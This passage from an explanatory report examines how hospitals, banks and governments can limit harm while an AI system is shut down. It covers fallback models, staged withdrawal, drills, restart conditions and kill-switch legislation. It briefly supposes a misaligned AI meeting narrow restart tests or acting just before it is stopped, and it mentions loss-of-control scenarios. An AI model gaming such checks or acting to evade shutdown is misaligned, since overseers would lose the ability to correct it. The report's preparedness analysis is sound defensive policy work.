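| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Two new models, for all users | Anthropic's older models and other companies' AI | Off within five hours of the order; fully restored after almost 19 days | Anthropic and its customers |
| OpenAI, August | Some training | OpenAI's existing products | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI |
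| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI's existing products | 11 days | OpenAI |
| The Pentagon | All use of Anthropic's products | Models from other companies | Phased out over more than six months | The Pentagon and Anthropic |

The Pentagon's slow exit fits the prediction best, although the Pentagon is a customer and O'Brien and colleagues were writing about developers. Anthropic's refusal in June fits less well, because few customers can have depended on a model that was three days old, so integration explains little of its reluctance. More likely, the company was confident in its safeguards and wanted to avoid the commercial damage of a recall. None of these cases involved a developer voluntarily withdrawing a model its customers relied on.

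People probably hesitate to suspend AI systems more often than these cases suggest. A suspension makes the news, but a company that considers one and decides against it has no reason to tell anybody.

In 2026, decision-makers accepted the losses from stopping an AI when those losses were small, fell mainly on other people, or could be spread over months. None of them had to choose whether to accept a large and sudden loss of a service they depended on themselves, and they might have refused if they had.

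## Ways to shorten the period and make it safer

People are more likely to accept losing a service they depend on if they have taken steps beforehand to limit the loss. Preparation can make the disruption less severe, shorten it, or reduce exposure to other harm while it lasts, but few measures do all three.

The table uses the earlier example of the bank with little spare capacity, where 100 payments an hour need review. The bank's staff can review 15 an hour by hand and 110 once the AI is back. Each row changes one thing about an eight-hour stop.

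| Preparation | Largest backlog | Length of the window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 680 payments | 76 hours |
| Staff practise until they can review 30 an hour by hand | 560 | 64 hours |
| Extra staff raise capacity after the restart to 120 an hour | 680 | 42 hours |
| During the stop, staff review only the larger payments, 60 an hour | 360 | 44 hours |
| The bank stops the AI for half the payments, clears the backlog, then does the other half | 340 | 84 hours |
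| Staff use a weaker AI and review 85 an hour | 120 | 20 hours |

The weaker AI does best here because it keeps most reviews going. Stopping in two stages halves the largest backlog but lengthens the window. That may still be worthwhile, because a backlog of 340 stays below 500, the point at which customers' phone calls would keep the queue growing. The figures are invented and don't measure exposure.

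### Falling back to a weaker AI

Under a proposal known as *safe fallback*, regulators would require AI suppliers to prepare for their systems being switched off, much as they require hospitals to have backup power. For each important use, the supplier would choose a weaker but more trustworthy replacement, often an older AI model, and test switching to it in advance.

Suppose the bank's supplier finds credible evidence that its newest model is approving payments it should hold. The supplier warns the bank and immediately switches the bank's requests to last year's model, for which it has already adapted the instructions. That model is worse at judging unusual payments, so analysts check every payment above £10,000 themselves. They review 85 payments an hour. Engineers correct the fault in eight hours, and the analysts clear the backlog 12 hours later.

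Suppliers already send some requests to weaker models, as Anthropic does when Fable 5's filter blocks them. Moving every customer to a weaker model at once would be a much bigger job. The computers that ran the stronger model could run the weaker one, unless the computers are part of the problem.

The main weakness is that the older model may share the fault, as the hospital's two triage models could. The bank would then wrongly believe it had fixed the problem. The older model may also depend on the same supplier and infrastructure. If a government order or a failed computing centre stops the supplier, the bank loses both models.

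The bank can test the older model on the cases that the newer one got wrong, but this won't reveal a fault that nobody has noticed. A model from another supplier, running on the bank's own computers, would remove the dependence on one supplier and its infrastructure. The bank would have to maintain that model and retest it whenever the bank's software changed. It would still need people who can review the most important payments by hand, and they get little practice if another AI is always available.

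### Choosing what to stop first and what to keep going

In a staged withdrawal, an organisation switches off the AI one part at a time, so staff never have to take over everything at once. The order should depend on how much danger each step removes relative to the disruption it causes. Suppose that, at the invented hospital, stopping the triage system removes 60 units of expected harm and causes 20 units of disruption. Stopping drug ordering removes 10 and causes 30, and stopping the scheduler removes 30 and causes 200. The hospital should stop triage first and may never need to stop the scheduler.

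Perez points out that cutting the power to an AI system can destroy the logs that investigators need, so staff should save the logs first. None of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed specifies the order of steps for stopping a system.

Staging takes time, so like the partial withdrawals discussed earlier, it is a poor choice in an emergency.

A defined minimum service sets out in advance what must continue however badly the switch goes. For the hospital, this might mean triage for every arrival, emergency surgery, and operations for patients who can't safely wait. It makes the loss of capacity less harmful by directing staff to the patients who need them most, though it doesn't increase the number they can treat.

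A minimum service also has to cover work that has already begun. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports that four emergency operations were in progress and 32 patients were in the emergency room just before a planned 90-minute shutdown of the hospital's information system.

A minimum level of service that is safe for a day may be unsafe for a month, because patients get sicker when their care is postponed. At the bank, criminals who learn that staff review only larger payments can split a theft into smaller ones. The plan should therefore include a time limit for each reduction.

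### Practising without the AI

Regularly working without the AI can make the vulnerable period shorter and less severe, because staff stay quicker at doing the work themselves and discover which lists or passwords are missing. The evidence that drills help comes mainly from hospitals, and none of it concerns withdrawing an AI.

*Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* describes four Swiss hospital pharmacies that each held two exercises, at least four months apart, simulating disasters with about fifty casualties. On average, staff carried out 69% of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second. The time they took to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5, and assessors' average rating of their actions rose from 3.0 to 3.6 out of 5.

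These are large improvements, but there were only four pharmacies, and all four did both exercises, so there is no comparison with pharmacies that skipped the first. Staff may also have learned what the assessors were looking for. After the first exercise, three of the pharmacies wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved the one it had. Some of the gain may have come from better plans rather than from practice, although the first exercise prompted the planning.

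Other evidence is weaker. In the survey *COVID-19 Critical Care Simulations*, 80% of respondents said that simulations had improved their institution's preparedness a lot or a great deal. But they were judging their own institutions, and people who put effort into an exercise tend to think it was worthwhile.

When Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots without automation, the pilots could still handle the aircraft, but many made mistakes when they had to navigate or diagnose a fault. A drill that only checks whether nurses can fill in the paper triage form could therefore miss the harder part, which is deciding who is sickest.

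Drills can also do harm. Patients may wait longer, and a nurse who is out of practice may rank someone too low. The hospital can reduce this danger by leaving the AI running but showing its ranking only to a supervisor, who can step in if the nurses miss something serious. This won't help if the AI makes the same mistake. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, a pilot study from Saudi Arabia, recommends frequent drills, for example twice a year, but warns that limited and badly designed ones can reduce staff's awareness of disasters.

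The number of cases lost to drills depends heavily on the size of each drill. In an earlier example, a good fallback let the invented hospital handle 160 scheduled cases a day without its scheduler instead of 120, which prevented 1,200 cancellations over a 30-day stop. A full-day drill at 160 cases means cancelling 40. If the whole hospital drills every month, it loses 480 cases a year, so the drills save more cases than they lose only if the chance of a real stop is above 40% a year.

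If each of the hospital's ten departments practises separately twice a year, the loss falls to 80 cases and the required chance to only about 7%. Adding one drill a year for the whole hospital raises the loss to 120 cases and the required chance to 10%. The extra drill is probably worthwhile because separate drills can't test whether departments can coordinate by telephone. These figures assume that practice explains the whole difference between the good and the neglected fallback.

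Rehearsing in a simulation can save time. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* describes a rehearsal that used a virtual copy of a hospital. Training took about 70 minutes less than with the previous year's method, and staff completed all the simulated tasks. But the evaluation rated the platform's readiness at only 70%, partly because it was not intuitive to use. A virtual hospital also can't show how staff will cope with a crowded waiting room in the third week of an outage.

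### Spare capacity and second suppliers

Spare staff help an organisation clear its backlog. Stocks of goods such as water and medicines can cover only the first hours or days, when output is lowest.

Spare capacity, such as extra nurses, costs money every year and may never be needed. In the earlier model of the hospital's decision, shortening the window from 30 days to 15 reduced its expected cost from 254 to 131. If the chance of a withdrawal is 5% a year, that saving is worth only about 6 a year, too little to pay for many nurses. But the same nurses could also help in an epidemic, a cyberattack or an ordinary computer failure. If the chance of needing them for any of these is 20% a year, and the saving is similar each time, they are worth about 25 a year. Spare capacity that is useful in many kinds of emergency is therefore easier to justify than a reserve that can only replace one AI.

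Hospitals could share the cost of a common reserve of nurses. This works if one hospital switches off its AI, but the reserve will be too small if they all do so on the same day.

A second AI supplier can keep more of the service going, but only if the organisation has already connected and tested the supplier's system. The bank could send 30% of its payments to a second supplier every day. It would then know that the second system works, and a stop at the main supplier would leave that 30% unaffected. However, the bank would have to pay for two contracts and test and secure two systems.

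Two suppliers may still depend on the same cloud provider or computing centre. Security companies quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* advise organisations to list where they use AI models and what each model depends on, and to avoid relying on one provider. These companies sell security products, but the advice is sensible and making a list takes little effort. The article also reports that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by Kiteworks, a software company, lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Many organisations would therefore have trouble shutting down their AI systems, before they switched to a fallback.

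### Security during the switch

Extra security reduces exposure but usually slows the recovery a little. If IT staff spend ten minutes checking each borrowed nurse before creating a computer account, checking 60 nurses takes ten hours. The hospital can avoid most of that delay by checking nurses from neighbouring hospitals in advance.

Staff also need to know that an order to stop the AI is genuine. Perez warns that if a system obeys anyone who plausibly tells it to stop, an impostor can take control of it. He recommends authenticating both the order and the authority of the person giving it, by a method that doesn't rely on the AI. Authentication can also block a genuine order if the only person with the right credentials is on holiday, so at least two people should have them.

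Perez also proposes delaying actions that people can't reverse. For example, a bank could hold certain transfers before settling them, and a computer system could keep deleted files recoverable for a time. This limits what an AI can do just before it stops and what a criminal can do while staff are distracted. Perez would delay only actions dangerous enough to justify it, because waiting can also do harm.

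### Agreeing when to restart

A director is less likely to restart a faulty AI under pressure if she has already agreed on the conditions for bringing it back. The hospital might require that engineers explain why the system ranked women with chest pain too low, and that the corrected version rank a set of past cases correctly. Someone who does not work for the supplier or run the overloaded departments should certify that both conditions have been met.

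The hospital should then bring the system back one department at a time, with staff checking its rankings, and set an end date for any extra permissions it receives while they clear the backlog. This gradual return lengthens the vulnerable period. If the conditions for bringing the system back are too strict, the hospital may go without a safe system for months, and the director will be tempted to ignore them. If the conditions cover only the fault that people noticed, a misaligned AI could meet them.

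Anthropic's models returned in June 2026 through a similar sequence of repair, government check and staged access, but Perez notes that no statute required this. He found no AI instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have paid more attention to stopping AI than to keeping services going afterwards. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state. Article 15 says only that suppliers may use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust. A hospital's scheduling system could therefore stop safely and still leave nobody able to book an operation.

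These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every version of it under their control, and to state in advance when they would do so. It would also have required them to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but they could do that without preparing a fallback, and a developer may know very little about the hospitals that use its model.

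The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closer. It would require large developers to be able to stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order proportionate action after certain serious incidents. Its graduated measures run from slowing a model down to shutting it off, and include switching to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would have to consider these measures and the risk that they could disrupt critical infrastructure, but would not have to require them.

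After an emergency order, the bill would require the developer to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. That is useful, but a hospital that first hears of a shutdown when it happens has little time to print its bed lists. Because the bill places its duties on developers, it would not require the hospital to practise for a shutdown or keep spare staff.

The bill has not become law. On 26 November 2026 it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026).

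Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks, utilities and other providers of essential services to sustain a defined minimum during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or maintaining the water supply. Rules for each sector would set this minimum. The authority that can order a shutdown would also need a plan to keep working without the AI it had stopped. Existing American continuity rules for health care, electricity and banking cover emergencies and recovery, but Perez says none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI.

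This proposal addresses the right problem, but organisations could comply with a plan they have never tested. Regulators would need to watch drills or see their results. They would also need to set the minimum carefully, since an organisation under financial pressure may treat it as a target and cut everything above it.

### Preparing governments

A government that orders a wide shutdown will need practical capabilities as well as legal power. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) list 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis, such as the ability to contain a model already in use. They rated 13 of these against invented scenarios involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks, asking whether a competent government could improvise each capability in time and whether the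 response would fail without it.

They judged that governments would generally have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of them at once. If a government has a 90% chance of having each of those 12 ready, and the chances are independent, it has a 28% chance of having all 12 ready.

An incomplete response can still save lives, so Mengesha and colleagues' conclusion that a government with only some of these capabilities may effectively have none is too strong as a general claim. Their yes-or-no test of what is necessary leaves little room for partial success. They call their numbers illustrative because they did the rating themselves and rated each capability at most twice.

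Their practical advice doesn't depend on the numbers. They recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, and checking the working relationships between government, AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. Both measures are cheap compared with keeping hundreds of spare staff, and would help most in the first hours of a shutdown, when it may be unclear who is in charge.

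### Competition and needless stops

Competition can push companies to cut preparation. Suppose two banks offer the same service, but one spends 3% more because it keeps spare analysts and runs drills. In a year without a stop, customers notice only its higher prices. If stops are rare, the prepared bank may lose business for a decade before its preparation helps, and its managers may cut the spare staff long before then.

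There is little direct evidence of this happening to AI fallbacks. Mengesha and colleagues describe a related problem, arguing that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint among AI developers. A common minimum like the one Perez proposes would help by imposing similar costs on every bank in a country, though foreign competitors might escape them.

Making shutdowns less harmful could also lead people to switch AI off too readily. In the hospital model, a full withdrawal causes a loss of 304 with a 30-day window and 181 with a 15-day window. If the shorter window leads the hospital to make two needless withdrawals instead of one, the total loss rises from 304 to 362.

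However, some of the additional stops will prevent disasters, and a director who properly weighs the harm a stop causes will order one only when the danger justifies it. The objection is stronger when the person ordering the stop doesn't suffer the consequences. A national official who hears that hospitals have good fallbacks may stop an AI on weak evidence and leave the hospitals to deal with the backlog. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards.

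The best way to prevent needless stops is to require good reasons for them, rather than to leave them painful for everyone. Perez would require an emergency order to state its reasons, limit disruption to other users, set conditions for restarting the AI, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. Those affected could ask for a prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a developer request reconsideration within 48 hours, but it gives no such right to the hospitals that depend on the model. The order would stay in force in the meantime.
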